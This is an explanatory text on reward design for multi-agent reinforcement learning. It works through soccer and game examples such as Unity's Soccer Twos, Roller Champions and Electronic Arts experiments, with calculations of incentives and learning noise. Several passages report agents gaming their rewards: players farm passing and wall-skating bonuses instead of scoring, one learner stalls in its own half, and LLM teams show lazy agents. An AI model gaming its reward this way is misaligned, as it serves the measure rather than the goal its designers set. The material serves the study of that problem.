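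Individual rewards can also fail to encourage an agent to make room for a teammate. *It Takes Two to Tangram* (Knaußt, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) trains the pieces of a tangram, a puzzle of seven flat shapes, to slide across a table into known positions. Each piece is an agent. Its individual reward increases when it moves quickly toward its position and when it arrives there, and decreases when it touches another piece or leaves the working area. In a tightly packed figure, a piece that arrives early may close the only gap through which another piece could pass, but its individual reward would be lower if it waited. The full reward therefore needs a term for completing the figure, which the paper includes as a shared incentive.

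Individual reward can still work well with current learning methods when most of the necessary work produces events that the reward counts. *Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry* (2026) compares the two kinds of reward in StarCraft II battles between five learning units and five units run by the game's built-in AI. The individual reward divides the team's reward among the units according to how much damage each does. A unit that draws enemy fire away from the others gets no reward for it, but doing damage is a large part of every unit's job.

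Individually rewarded teams won 48% of their test battles, and teams given the team reward won 39%. This difference could easily be due to chance, because there were only three training runs for each reward and the individually rewarded runs had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. When units had no information about their own type, the win rates fell to 39% and 24%, respectively. That gap is larger than the variation between runs, but there were again only three runs for each reward.

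The individually rewarded units also chose slightly more varied actions than the others, whereas Balch's individually rewarded robots became identical. The comparison is inexact because the StarCraft units were of three types with different abilities and all shared one network.

The same study trained teams of 48 agents in Tribal Village, a game where agents gather resources, build and compete for territory. The best individually rewarded policy earned 74% of the return of a hand-written program, and the policy trained with the team reward earned 58%. Both won 84% of their test games. Each result comes from one selected policy, so the evidence is weaker than repeated training runs would provide. In the StarCraft battles, no player has to stay behind to guard a goal, so the individual reward's success there does not contradict Balch's result in soccer.

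### Bonuses for passing and wall skating

Individual rewards can also cause trouble when a designer adds them to a team reward that already works. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (Iskander, Alonso and colleagues, 2020) describes training players for a three-against-three video game on an oval skating track. A team has to carry the ball past a series of checkpoints before it can score. Every team member received a reward of 2 for each point scored and a smaller reward for each checkpoint passed.

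The developers wanted the players to pass more often and to skate on the walls, so they tried an extra reward for each. In both cases the players learned to collect the extra reward and stopped scoring. The wall-skating reward went only to the player with the ball and rose with its height on the wall, up to 0.003.

This bonus is small compared with the reward for a goal, but a player could collect it repeatedly, like the bonus for touching the ball. Staying on the wall indefinitely at the maximum height would be worth 0.003/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. That is 0.3 at γ = 0.99 and 3 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.999, staying on the wall would be worth more than scoring one point immediately. At γ = 0.99, ignoring the checkpoint rewards, it would be worth more only if the point were more than about 190 decisions away. The bonus has an additional advantage early in training, when players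 rarely complete the checkpoints, because they can find it long before they find a goal.

Passing and wall skating both appeared consistently once the developers went back to rewarding only checkpoints and points. Players skated on the walls to avoid opponents and passed to teammates waiting at the next checkpoint. They also took up attacking and defensive positions depending on the state of the game, including guarding the goal when the opponents could score. Neither passing nor wall skating needed its own bonus, because both helped the team to score and the team was already rewarded for scoring.

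How well the players defended depended on the size of the team's penalty when its opponents earned a reward. With no penalty, the players quickly learned to score goals worth several points but took longer to learn to defend. With a penalty equal to the opponents' reward, they defended cautiously and never tried for those larger goals. Iskander and colleagues got the best balance with a penalty of half the opponents' reward. Players then attempted the larger goals often and also developed sophisticated defensive strategies.

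## Giving every player the same team reward

A team reward covers every kind of supporting work. A striker that draws two defenders out of position gets the same reward of 1 for the goal as the teammate that scores it, so the designer needs no separate formula for drawing defenders away. Whatever its teammates do, the choice that earns a player the most reward is also best for the team. Yet teams with a team reward sometimes end up with a player that does almost nothing, or several that all do the same job.

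In a team with a shared reward, a player may stand idle because of its incentives, because its practice hurts the team, or because the reward is noisy. Each cause needs a different remedy, but a viewer can rarely tell which is at work from a match recording, because the player stands still in all three cases.

### When effort costs a player more than it gains

Suppose that running back to defend adds 0.10 to the team result but subtracts 0.03 from the player's own reward, perhaps as a penalty for using energy. A player that receives the whole team result gains 0.07 by running, so it runs. If five players split the result equally, the one that runs receives only 0.02 of the extra 0.10 but still loses the full 0.03, so it does better by 0.01 if it stays where it is. Its teammates face the same choice, and if all five stay, each misses the 0.07 it would have gained if they had all run.

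Effort is worthwhile for a player whose share of the team result is above 0.3 (0.03/0.10). With these numbers, three players who split the result equally would all work, and four would all be idle.

The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this problem for human teams in "Moral Hazard in Teams" (1982). In his model, each member chooses how hard to work and bears the cost of its own effort. Nobody can observe the others' effort, so pay can depend only on what the team produces, and the members divide all of it among themselves. A member with a fixed share sᵢ of the output works harder until

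sᵢ × (extra output from a little more effort) = extra cost of that effort

The best amount of effort for the team is the one at which the extra output equals the extra cost. A member receives only a fraction sᵢ of the extra output, so it chooses that amount only if its share is 1. Because the shares add up to 1, at most one member can have a share of 1. Holmström proved that more elaborate ways of dividing the output also fail, as long as the payments always add up to what the team produced. One solution he described drops that condition by having an outsider promise to pay every member if the output reaches a target, and keep the output if it falls short.

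A designer of learning agents can give every player the full team reward, because rewards are only numbers and don't have to add up to the team's total. When a team of five scores a goal, each player can receive 1. If effort carries no penalty, this gives no player an incentive to free-ride. Dividing the reward by five doesn't create one either, because a fifth of the gain from a player's effort is still more than nothing. The incentive arises when a player receives only part of the benefit of its effort but bears the whole penalty for it.

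Effort costs occur in practice. The bonus for leftover battery power in Li and Li's drone missions works like one, because a drone that flies less keeps more of its charge. Under an undivided team reward, a cost of 0.03 makes a player skip any run worth less than 0.03 goals. That may be the right decision if the designer cares about energy as well as goals, but if only goals matter, the cost should be zero or very small. A penalty for each time step is different, since a player can't avoid it by standing still.

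### When practice costs the team goals

When every player gets the same team reward, a player may learn to be idle even though it gains nothing from idleness. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this "lazy agent" problem with a two-player soccer team rewarded for the number of goals it scores. One player becomes the better scorer, and its teammate learns to avoid shooting because the outcome is worse on average when the teammate shoots.

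Suppose the better player scores with 20% of its shots and the weaker one with 5%. Each time the weaker player shoots instead of leaving the shot to its teammate, the team loses 0.15 goals on average, so training makes the weaker player less likely to shoot again. But suppose 500 practice shots would raise its success rate to 25%. The team would lose at most 75 goals during the practice, recover them over the next 1,500 shots, and be better off from then on. The usual learning algorithms don't account for this improvement, because they estimate how much reward a shot brings at the player's present level of skill.

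The team reward gives the weaker player a sound incentive here, because it would favour that player's shots if 25% of them already scored. Increasing the reward for goals would not help, because it would make good and bad shots alike count for more, and the weaker player would still have a 5% chance of scoring compared with its teammate's 20%. An individual reward for goals would keep the weaker player shooting, because a 5% chance of a reward is better than none, but the team would score fewer goals at first.

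Sunehag and colleagues also observed lazy agents in their own experiments, which gave pairs of agents in small mazes a single team reward. In one task, Fetch, the agents carry items through one or two narrow corridors. Pairs with separate networks had the lazy-agent problem in this task even though they were trained with a method that estimates each agent's share of the team's expected return. Pairs that shared a network did better.

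They credit the soccer example to Hausknecht (2016), in *Cooperation and Communication in Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which presents a related result. Hausknecht trained two attackers in half-field offense, a simulated soccer task in which the attackers try to score in one goal. He compared three arrangements with no opponents on the pitch. In the first, a single network received both players' observations and chose both players' actions. In the second, each player had a network, and the two networks shared some layers. In the third, the networks were separate but learned from a common store of both players' experience.

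The single controller used only one of the two players. Both kinds of sharing made the players' policies more alike, which can help both learn the task. The common store of experience left the smallest gap in performance between them. Sharing probably helps because a skill one player discovers soon becomes available to the other, so the weaker scorer has less time to fall behind and learn to leave the ball alone.

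One attacker can score in an empty goal without help, so the idle player may have done Hausknecht's team little harm. A team reward gives players no reason to involve a teammate who adds nothing. A harder version of the task had one opponent, and Hausknecht expected the attackers to score more reliably if they learned to cross the ball. Players with either kind of sharing scored reasonably often, but they relied on individual attacks and never learned to pass or cross. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement*, a later paper on learning in robot soccer, gives a less favourable account of the same experiment, reporting that the players scored alone and unreliably. Sharing can get an idle player involved without teaching the two players to do different jobs.

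A player can also remain idle when it has no teammate. With goals as the only reward, Hausknecht's single attacker never learned to approach the ball. It learned to score when the reward also included terms for getting closer to the ball, kicking it and moving it toward the goal. A designer can train an idle player alone, and if it still learns nothing, a competent teammate is not the cause. Researchers have since found lazy agents in teams of language models.

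### When luck hides what a player contributes

Luck and teammates' play also add noise to a team reward, and the number of extra trials this noise requires is easy to calculate for the goalkeeper in the first worked case. If the goalkeeper stays, its team has a 0.20 chance of scoring and a 0.10 chance of conceding. If it advances, those chances rise to 0.28 and 0.25.

Each play brings a team reward of 1, −1 or 0. If s is the chance of scoring and c the chance of conceding, the mean is s − c. The square of the reward is 1 whenever either team scores, so the variance is

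V = s + c − (s − c)²

A penalty of 1 for conceding, with no reward for scoring, has a mean of −c and a variance of c(1 − c). These are the values for both rewards:

| Reward | Mean if the keeper stays | Mean if it advances | Difference | Variance if it stays | Variance if it advances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.290 | 0.529 |
| Penalty for conceding | −0.10 | −0.25 | 0.15 | 0.090 | 0.188 |

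After N trials of each choice, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √((V₀ + V₁)/N), where V₀ and V₁ are the variances for staying and advancing. The true difference D is two standard errors wide when

N = 4(V₀ + V₁)/D²

For the team reward, this gives 4 × 0.819/0.07², or about 670 trials of each choice. For the penalty, it gives 4 × 0.2775/0.15², or about 50. With these numbers of trials, the worse choice would still look better about 2% of the time.

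The penalty needs 13 to 14 times fewer trials than the team reward. Its lower variance accounts for a factor of about 3, since goals at the other end no longer affect the keeper's reward. The remaining factor of about 4.6 comes from the larger difference in average reward between the keeper's two choices. Under the team reward, the 0.08 extra goals the team scores when the keeper advances offset part of the 0.15 extra goals it concedes. The penalty gives a faster answer partly because it ignores the extra goals scored, even though they help the team.

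In the worked example where the team needs another attacker, leaving out that half gives the wrong answer. It takes about 200 trials of each choice to see from the team reward that advancing is better, and about 350 to conclude wrongly from the penalty that staying is better. A narrower reward therefore doesn't always speed up learning, even for the player whose job it describes.

The calculation also assumes that the player learns from each play separately. Suppose instead that the keeper makes one such decision in a match of ten similar plays and learns from the final goal difference. The other nine plays each add a variance of about 0.29, so the number of trials for each choice rises from 670 plays to about 4,900 matches.

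Learning algorithms commonly subtract a predicted return, called a baseline, from the actual return. Kapoor shows that this can reduce the variance of policy updates without changing their average. A baseline can account for the strength of the opponent or the position of the ball, but it cannot predict which of the other nine plays will end in a goal.

Noise causes idleness mainly in players who contribute little. If a covering run adds 0.01 to the team result and each play has a variance of about 0.29, a player needs about 23,000 trials of running and 23,000 of standing still to tell them apart. Until then, its preference depends largely on chance. Training for longer, or averaging over more matches before each update, can help, but not when the player correctly finds that the effort outweighs the gain.

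Sunehag and colleagues also point out that a player that sees only part of the game can receive a "spurious" reward for something a teammate did out of its sight. If a defender is standing still when its striker scores at the other end, the reward reinforces standing still. Over many trials this evens out, because the striker scores about as often when the defender is doing something else, but a few early goals may be enough to start a habit. Changes in teammates' behaviour also look like chance to the player. Sunehag and colleagues cite an earlier result by Claus and Boutilier, in which two independent learners could not distinguish each other's exploration from randomness in the game and failed at a problem with only three actions each.

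### Choosing who attacks and who defends

A team can also do badly when every player is active and the reward has no noise. Suppose two players each choose to attack or defend, and both receive the team reward below.

| | Player 2 attacks | Player 2 defends |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 attacks** | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| **Player 1 defends** | 0.10 | 0 |

The team wants one attacker and one defender, and it does not matter which player does which job. If both players have the same policy and receive the same observation, they have the same probability p of attacking. With independent choices, one attacks and the other defends with probability 2p(1 − p), and both attack with probability p². The expected team reward is

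0.10 × 2p(1 − p) − 0.05p² = 0.20p − 0.25p²

The expected team reward is highest when each player attacks with probability p = 0.4, where it equals 0.04 per play. The players then take different jobs in 48% of plays, both defend in 36% and both attack in 16%. On average, they earn 0.06 less per play than a team that divides the work, and a better learning algorithm cannot close this gap as long as their policies and observations are identical. Multiplying the team reward by ten would not change the best value of p.

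If each player's observation includes its number, one shared network can have player 1 attack and player 2 defend, which earns the full 0.10. In their maze experiments, Sunehag and colleagues found that identifying agents this way helped when two agents had to pass each other in a narrow corridor. One has to give way, and two identical agents have no basis for deciding which.

In Checkers, another of their tasks, it matters which agent takes which job. The maze contains apples and lemons. An apple adds 10 to the team's reward if one agent eats it and 1 if the other does, and a lemon subtracts 10 or 1 in the same way. The second agent should therefore eat the lemons that block the path and leave the apples to its partner. With a team reward, both agents benefit from this sacrifice. But sharing a network caused difficulties here, because the values the network had to learn were ten times larger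 for one agent than for the other.

Starting positions can replace numbers. If one player always starts closer to its own goal, a shared policy can learn to defend from that position. This earns 0.10 as long as the starting positions differ in the way they did during training.

Players that remember earlier plays can divide the jobs as they go. Suppose each player chooses a job at random in the first play. After each play, it keeps its job if the two players chose different jobs, and chooses at random again if they chose the same one. On average, they choose the same job once before they divide the work. Over 20 plays they earn about 0.094 per play, almost the full amount. The random choice is essential because identical players that followed a fixed rule in identical situations would keep changing jobs together.

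Separate policies can also divide the work. Let the players attack with probabilities p and q. The expected team reward is now 0.10p + 0.10q − 0.25pq, and it changes with player 1's probability at a rate of

0.10 − 0.25q

Player 1 earns more by attacking more often if player 2 attacks less than 40% of the time, and by defending if player 2 attacks more than that. Suppose chance early in training leaves player 1 attacking 45% of the time (p = 0.45) and player 2 attacking 35% of the time (q = 0.35). The rate is then 0.0125 for player 1 and −0.0125 for player 2, so each update moves them further apart until one always attacks and the other always defends. Two identical policies would have stopped at 0.4. This may be how Balch's robots, which had separate policies, divided up the work under a team reward.

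### Soccer teams with controlled diversity

In *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) at the University of Cambridge tested how much the players on a soccer team should differ. They gave every player the same team reward, which was positive for scoring a goal and negative for conceding one. It also included a smaller reward for moving the ball closer to the opponents' goal. No part of the reward depended on a player's role.

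To measure diversity, Bettini and colleagues put two players' policies in the same situation and calculated the distance between the actions they would take. They averaged this distance over many situations and all pairs of players. A score of 0 means every player would act exactly as its teammates would in its place.

They also controlled the score during training. Each player's action is the sum of a part that all the players share and a part of its own:

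player's action = shared part + (target diversity / current diversity) × player's own part

For example, suppose the shared part is a forward push of 0.3 and the players' own parts are +0.5 and −0.5, so their pushes would differ by 1.0. With a target of 0.2, the method multiplies their own parts by 0.2, and the pushes become 0.4 and 0.2. The target sets only the average difference over all situations, so the players can differ in any way that meets it. They can act alike in most situations, such as when dribbling, and very differently in a few.

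The opponents followed a hand-written program. The learning team first practised scoring without opposition, then faced opponents whose speed, precision and decisions improved during training. Every player could see its teammates, the opponents and the ball. A match ended with a goal or after 500 time steps. A team's score was 1 if it got the goal in every match and −1 if its opponents got the goal in every match.

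In two-against-two matches, when teammates had identical policies, both usually chased the ball. Teams with no limit on diversity did better, but the best teams had an intermediate diversity target. For players that could only push the ball, a target of 0.2 worked better than 0.1 or 0.5. For players that could also kick, and so had more ways to differ, the best target was 0.75.

The more varied teams learned to pass. In one recorded attack, a player ran straight to the opponents' goal without going near the ball, and its teammate dribbled along the side and crossed the ball to it. Another team learned to have one player block an opponent while the other took the ball undisturbed. The blocker receives the same team reward as the scorer.

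The five-against-five results were similar. When the players could not kick, teams with controlled diversity averaged a score of about 1, and teams with identical policies averaged 0.75. When they could kick, teams with controlled diversity again did best, but teams with no limit on diversity failed to learn the game. Bettini and colleagues attribute this to the loss of shared skills, since players that differ in everything each have to learn to dribble separately.

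A goalkeeper appeared in both versions, although all the players had the same body and the same reward. One player stayed in its own goal area, waited for attackers and made repeated saves, and it differed clearly from its teammates on the diversity measurements. In the recorded matches, the keeper was player 3 on the team that could not kick and player 5 on the team that could.

Bettini and colleagues then played their best team with a diversity target of 0.2 against their best team with identical policies. Both had scored about 1 against the hand-written opponents, which shows that identical policies do not always play badly. Over 10,000 matches, the more varied team won 50.6%, had more possession and spent more time in the opponents' half. The test is useful because neither team had trained against the other. But it compares only one selected team of each kind, and the other soccer experiments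 had only three training runs per setting.

A goalkeeper could emerge even in a team with identical policies. Two players on a pitch are never in exactly the same situation, so one policy could send whichever player is deepest back to the goal. The paper goes too far in arguing that such a team cannot produce a goalkeeper because every player would do the same in the same situation. In another of its experiments, players with identical policies used position in much the same way. The teams had a large, slow goalie, medium-sized defenders, and small, fast attackers, and they trained in a formation with one player at the back, two in the middle and two in front. When Bettini and colleagues lined the players up in random order, the team with differing policies kept its roles. The players with identical policies all behaved alike, because they had been inferring their roles from where they started.

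Numbering the players is more robust to a change of formation, but it may not make learning easy. In a separate task, four agents started at a crossroads and received a team reward for food at the ends of four corridors. Identical agents all had to go to the same food. Agents that observed their own number could take different corridors, but they learned more slowly than agents with a required minimum of diversity and never matched their results. The diversity requirement helps when exploration is difficult because it makes agents try different behaviour from the start, while numbering only makes that behaviour possible.

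These experiments are good evidence that roles can emerge without role rewards. They do not show that a team reward alone is enough, because the best teams also had a diversity target. The designers had to choose this target, and players did worse when it was too high or too low. The conditions were also favourable, because players were rewarded for moving the ball forward, faced gradually increasing difficulty and could see the whole pitch. Developers at the video-game company Electronic Arts had less success with a team reward. A designer who needs a particular player in goal must also find a way to assign that job, since neither the team reward nor the diversity target determines who gets it.

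## Writing a different reward for each role

Role rewards let a designer decide which player should guard the goal instead of leaving it to chance. For each role, the designer has to choose which events add or subtract reward, how much the other roles' events affect its reward, and whether to reward holding a position. The designer also has to decide whether players can change roles during a match.

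### Choosing the events

Unity published several versions of its soccer rewards, so its examples are useful for comparing these choices. In the first version of Soccer Twos, the two-against-two game, each team had one striker and one keeper. Unity later removed the roles and gave every player the same reward. It then added Strikers Vs. Goalie, a separate game in which two strikers attack a goal guarded by one keeper. The table gives the documented reward values for *Soccer Twos Environment*, the change called *Soccer refactor*, and Strikers Vs. Goalie.

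| Game | Player | Own team scores | Own team concedes | Each time step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer Twos, first version | Striker | 1 | −0.1 | −0.001 |
| | Keeper | 0.1 | −1 | 0.001 |
| Soccer Twos without roles | Every player | 1 | −1 | −0.001 |
| Strikers Vs. Goalie | Striker | 1 | – | −0.001 |
| | Keeper | – | −1 | 0.001 |

The code did not always match these documented values. In the code that Unity replaced, the amount per step was 1/3,000, or about 0.0003. Comments beside the settings list the striker's penalty for a conceded goal as −1 and the keeper's reward for a goal as 0. Designers who copy a published reward should therefore check the code as well as the description.

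In Strikers Vs. Goalie, each role's reward covers everything its side has to do. The keeper has no teammate and no goal to attack, so the best its side can do is keep the ball out, and the strikers have no goal to defend. The time bonus also fits the keeper's job, since the keeper ends with −0.9 if it concedes after 100 steps and −0.4 if it holds out for 600. Unlike in the first Soccer Twos, the keeper's side has no striker whose goals would cut the bonus short.

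The same rewards would work badly in a full match, because the strikers would ignore the goals their team conceded and the keeper would never leave the goal line to help an attack.

Some jobs also end before the team succeeds. *ML-Agents v2.0 release* (Mattar, 2021) describes Dungeon Escape, a Unity example in which one agent must slay a dragon. Slaying it removes that agent from the game, and its teammates then pick up a key and escape. A reward for staying alive would teach the agent to avoid the dragon. Either a reward for slaying the dragon or a team reward that still reaches the agent after its removal would teach it to do its job. Unity's 2021 training method supports this kind of team reward, and a designer can add individual rewards to it.

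### How much to share in the other roles' events

In a full match, the striker's reward needs to depend partly on goals conceded, and the keeper's partly on goals scored. The moderate rewards suggested earlier gave the striker 1 for a goal and −0.5 for a concession, and the keeper 0.5 and −1. They led to no mistakes in the four worked cases, but in those cases the keeper was already in goal and the striker already upfield.

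Suppose instead that two players with identical bodies can each attack or defend, and that one has the striker's reward and the other has the keeper's. The table compares those moderate rewards with the goal and concession terms of Unity's first version. The chances are again made up, and they give the same team rewards as the earlier example in which two players divided these jobs.

| Choices | Chances (score, concede) | Team reward | Moderate striker | Moderate keeper | Unity's striker | Unity's keeper |
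|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attack | (0.30, 0.35) | −0.05 | 0.125 | −0.200 | 0.265 | −0.320 |
| One attacks, one defends | (0.20, 0.10) | 0.10 | 0.150 | 0 | 0.190 | −0.080 |
| Both defend | (0.05, 0.05) | 0 | 0.025 | −0.025 | 0.045 | −0.045 |

With the moderate rewards, the players can get stuck in each other's roles, because neither gains by switching alone. The player with the striker's reward earns 0.15 if it defends while its partner attacks, but would earn only 0.125 if it attacked too. The player with the keeper's reward earns 0 while attacking, and would earn −0.025 if it switched to defending while its partner was still defending.

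The team still has one attacker and one defender, so the swap does no harm in this example. It does harm in other situations, because the player in goal now has a striker's reward. That player loses only half as much for a goal conceded as it gains for a goal scored (b/a = 0.5), so it would leave the goal in the first worked case, where the team does better if it stays.

Unity's more extreme values rule out the swap because the striker earns more by attacking and the keeper earns more by defending, whatever the other does. But the same values also kept the striker upfield during a counter-attack and the keeper on its line when the team needed another attacker. Strong role rewards settle which player does which job, but they lead to more mistakes once the players are in place.

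Only one player needs a best choice that does not depend on what its partner does. The striker always does better by attacking if its b/a is below 0.4, and it comes back for the counter-attack if its b/a is above 0.35. A striker with a b/a of 0.38 meets both conditions, and a keeper with a b/a of 2 then does best by defending. In theory, players with these rewards make no mistakes in any of the situations.

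In practice, the striker would have trouble learning it. When its partner is also attacking, the striker earns 0.167 by attacking and 0.162 by defending. By the earlier formula, it would need about 80,000 trials of each choice to detect that difference reliably. A designer can assign the job more dependably by starting one player in front of its own goal or giving it a body that suits goalkeeping.

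The economist Eyal Winter studied a related problem among paid workers in "Incentives and Discrimination" (2004). Suppose two defenders can each run back to block a pass. The opponents' attack fails with probability 0.25 if neither runs, 0.5 if one runs and 1 if both run. Running lowers a player's reward by 1, and each player receives a bonus when the attack fails.

If both bonuses are 2.5, a player whose partner runs gains 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 by running too, which is more than the cost. A player whose partner stays would gain only 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625 by running, so it also stays. The players may therefore both run or both stay, and in either case neither has a reason to change.

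A bonus of 4.5 makes one player run whatever its partner does, because it gains 1.125 even if it runs alone. Its partner can then count on it to run, so a bonus of 2.5 is enough for the partner. The two bonuses total 7, whereas equal bonuses would have to total more than 8 to guarantee the same result. Winter proved that if each worker's effort adds more when more of the others are working, an employer must pay identical workers unequally to get them all to work at the lowest cost.

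A designer of learning agents gains nothing by keeping rewards small, and could give both players 4.5 or remove the penalty for running. Winter's result is therefore no reason to give unequal rewards to learning agents that all do the same job. His method does assign the jobs in the striker and keeper example, by making one player's choice independent of the others' so that the others can adapt to it.

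### Unity's change to one reward for all

According to Cohen, Unity's developers gave the striker and keeper fixed positions "to make the gameplay look reasonable", not to help them learn. Besides its own reward, the keeper had its own network, started nearer its goal and, unlike the striker, could not turn. Even with this help, Unity warned in its documentation that its trainer could not consistently train agents to play the game, and it had left a trained soccer policy out of recent releases for that reason.

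In February 2020, Unity removed the positions. All four players used one policy, could make the same movements, and gained 1 for a goal and lost 1 for conceding one. They also lost 0.0003 per time step, to encourage them to score. Cohen reports that the players still took on roles like goalie and striker.

His explanation is that each player could see where its teammate was. When one moved aggressively toward the ball, the other could drop back, and vice versa. This is plausible, and it would also let the players switch roles during a match.

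Cohen's evidence is a video of the trained players, and Unity had changed much more than the reward. It introduced self-play in the same release. *Soccer refactor* also raises the limit on training from 5 million steps to 50 million and doubles the width of the network's layers from 256 units to 512. Players could also now see behind them. Any of these changes could have made an unreliable game trainable. The example shows that two players can divide the work without role rewards, but not that the role rewards had prevented them from learning.

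### Attackers and defenders at Electronic Arts

In *On Multi-Agent Learning in Team Sports Games*, Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues (2019) at Electronic Arts changed the reward one term at a time. They trained players in a simplified simulator where a player can move in four directions, pass or shoot. The opponents followed the hand-written rules of a traditional game AI. Most of the learners used DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network.

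Zhao and colleagues began with one player on each side. With a reward of 1 for scoring and −1 for conceding, the learner scored 22% of the goals after the equivalent of about five years of play. It could score in an open net but did not learn to defend. They then added a reward of 0.8 for winning the ball and −0.8 for losing it. The learner began to chase its opponent, take the ball and shoot, and its share of the goals rose to 80%.

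A player cannot gain from this bonus by winning the ball repeatedly, but it can avoid the penalty by never risking the ball. A learner trained with another algorithm, PPO, wandered in its own half with the ball until time ran out, because the hand-written opponent did not chase it there. If an attack ends either in a goal or in losing the ball, and nothing afterwards counts, attacking is better than wandering only if the chance of scoring is above 0.8/1.8, or 44%, which few beginners would reach. Zhao and colleagues describe the behaviour as a poor local optimum of the algorithm, and the DQN learner did attack under the same reward.

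In a game with two players on each side, one player learned beside a hand-written teammate. The learner first received a team version of the possession reward, gaining 0.8 whenever either member of its team won the ball and losing 0.8 whenever either lost it. It learned neither to attack nor to defend, and its team lost overall.

They then counted only the learner's own gains and losses of the ball, and the learner became an attacker. When they added a penalty of 0.8 each time its teammate lost the ball to the opponents, the learner spent more time defending its own goal and, after winning the ball, passed to its teammate to score.

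For the last row of the table, the researchers kept the trained attacker as a fixed teammate and trained a second player beside it. The second player had the same reward as the attacker, yet it learned to protect the goal, win the ball back and pass it forward.

| Learner's possession reward | Teammate | Goals: learner | Goals: teammate | Goals: opponents | Team's possession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
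| Own gains and losses | Hand-written | 54% | 20% | 26% | 48% |
| Own gains and losses, plus penalty for teammate's losses | Hand-written | 20% | 46% | 34% | 58% |
| Own gains and losses | Trained attacker | 26% | 50% | 24% | 50% |

The penalty for the teammate's losses turned the learner into a defender and raised the team's possession from 48% to 58%, but the team's share of the goals fell from 74% to 66%. Zhao and colleagues count the defender as a success because it helped its teammate to score, which was one of their aims. They do not give the number of goals, and the shares are not enough to work out how much the goal difference per match changed.

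The final row is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a player's role depends on its teammates as well as its reward. The first learner had a teammate that scored little, so it could gain goals by attacking. The second learner already had an attacking teammate, so it became a defender. Two players trained in the same order with PPO also became an attacker and a defender. A designer can therefore produce different roles by training players one after another with the same reward. The team's 76% share of the goals is higher than in the other two rows, but its attacker was also a better teammate than the hand-written one.

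It is harder to explain why the team possession reward taught the learner nothing. It differs from the reward that produced a defender only in that it adds 0.8 when the teammate wins the ball. This term rewards the learner for something it did not do, but both rewards also penalize the learner when the teammate loses the ball, and that did not stop it from learning to defend. Zhao and colleagues call the work preliminary and report no repeated runs, so chance could account for some of the difference.

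They also tried to train both players at once with a single policy. They tested several rewards, including a team reward for goals and possession, but none produced a useful policy. A hand-written teammate behaves the same way throughout training, but here both players started untrained, and the policy also had to learn which combinations of their actions worked.

### Rewards for holding a position

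A more direct way to keep a player in its role is to reward it for being in the right place. The player then gets feedback at every step, long before it can save a shot or score. But it still earns the reward for staying there when the team needs it elsewhere.

In the fourth worked case, the team gains 0.10 if the keeper joins the attack. Suppose the keeper spends 40 steps at an average of 10 metres from its post and loses a small amount k per metre at each step, for a total of 400k. Under the team reward, it stays at home if k is above 0.00025. A keeper that gains 0.5 for a goal and loses 1 for a concession gains only 0.025 from the trip before this penalty, so a k of about 0.00006 is enough to keep it at home. A designer who sets k at 0.001, which looks small, in effect forbids the keeper to leave.

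To make a position reward less rigid, the designer can leave a wide area free of any penalty, let the expected position move with the ball, or reduce k to zero as training goes on. The designer can also use the potential-based form described earlier, in which the penalty for leaving the post and the reward for returning cancel out, apart from discounting. This helps a beginner find its post without forcing a skilled keeper to stay there.

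In *Two-stage training algorithm for AI robot soccer*, Kim, Vecchietti and colleagues (2021) combined position rewards with a team reward in simulated five-a-side matches. Each team had a goalkeeper, two defenders and two forwards. Robots in different roles also differed in mass, top speed and torque, which helped to distinguish the roles.

Each robot's role reward depended on its distance from the position expected of its role, its angle and speed relative to the ball, whether it had touched the ball in the last ten steps, and whether the ball had moved closer to the opponents' goal. The paper describes the expected position as the part specific to each role. The team reward included a large term for scoring and smaller terms for the ball's velocity and its distance from the opponents' goal. Neither reward, as defined, includes a term for conceding a goal. Training episodes lasted only 40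 frames, so most of them probably contained no goal at either end. In those episodes, the position and ball terms would have supplied nearly all the feedback.

At every time step, the method carries out two stages of training, one after the other. Both use Q-values, which are a network's estimates of the return that will follow an action. In the first stage, the method adds up the Q-values of the robots in a role to get Q_role. It compares this sum with a target made from the role reward R_role and the best estimate for the next situation:

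y_role = R_role + γ max Q_role(next situation)

L_role = Σ (y_role − Q_role)²

The loss L_role is the total squared error over a batch of stored play, and training adjusts the networks to reduce it. The goalkeeper has one network, the defenders share a second, and the forwards share a third.

In the second stage, a further network combines the three role estimates into one estimate for the team, Q_team, using the positions of all the robots and the ball. The method then repeats the comparison with the total reward:

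y_team = R_total + γ max Q_team(next situation)

L_team = Σ (y_team − Q_team)²

Kim and colleagues define R_total as the team reward plus all the role rewards. Reducing L_team also changes the robots' own networks, so a forward learns to increase its own role reward in the first stage and R_total in the second. Because R_total includes the role rewards, they affect each robot's training in both stages.

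The robots played recognisable roles. The goalkeeper moved to block shots and kicked the ball away when it could reach it. The defenders were active mainly when the ball was in their own half, and otherwise positioned themselves to guard against counter-attacks. The forwards stayed near the ball and kicked it toward the opponents' goal.

Kim and colleagues compared their team with three others trained with COMA, VDN and QMIX, methods for working out each agent's contribution to a shared reward. VDN is the value-decomposition method of Sunehag and colleagues. The table gives the two-stage team's average score in ten-minute matches, with its own goals first, and the percentage of matches it won.

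| Opponent's training method | After 100,000 episodes | After 200,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| COMA | 7.09–3.27, won 100% | 5.55–2.18, won 100% |
| VDN | 3.92–4.23, won 50% | 5.00–2.82, won 90% |
| QMIX | 3.82–4.55, won 20% | 3.45–3.00, won 80% |

The two-stage team was clearly better than the COMA team throughout. It lost most of its matches against QMIX, the strongest of the other three, after 100,000 episodes and won most of them after 200,000. Its final advantage over QMIX was only 0.45 goals per match, while each team's score varied by about 1.4 goals from match to match. The winning percentages are all multiples of ten, so each comparison probably used about ten matches. If so, the standard error of the goal difference is roughly 0.6, and the advantage could easily be due to chance.

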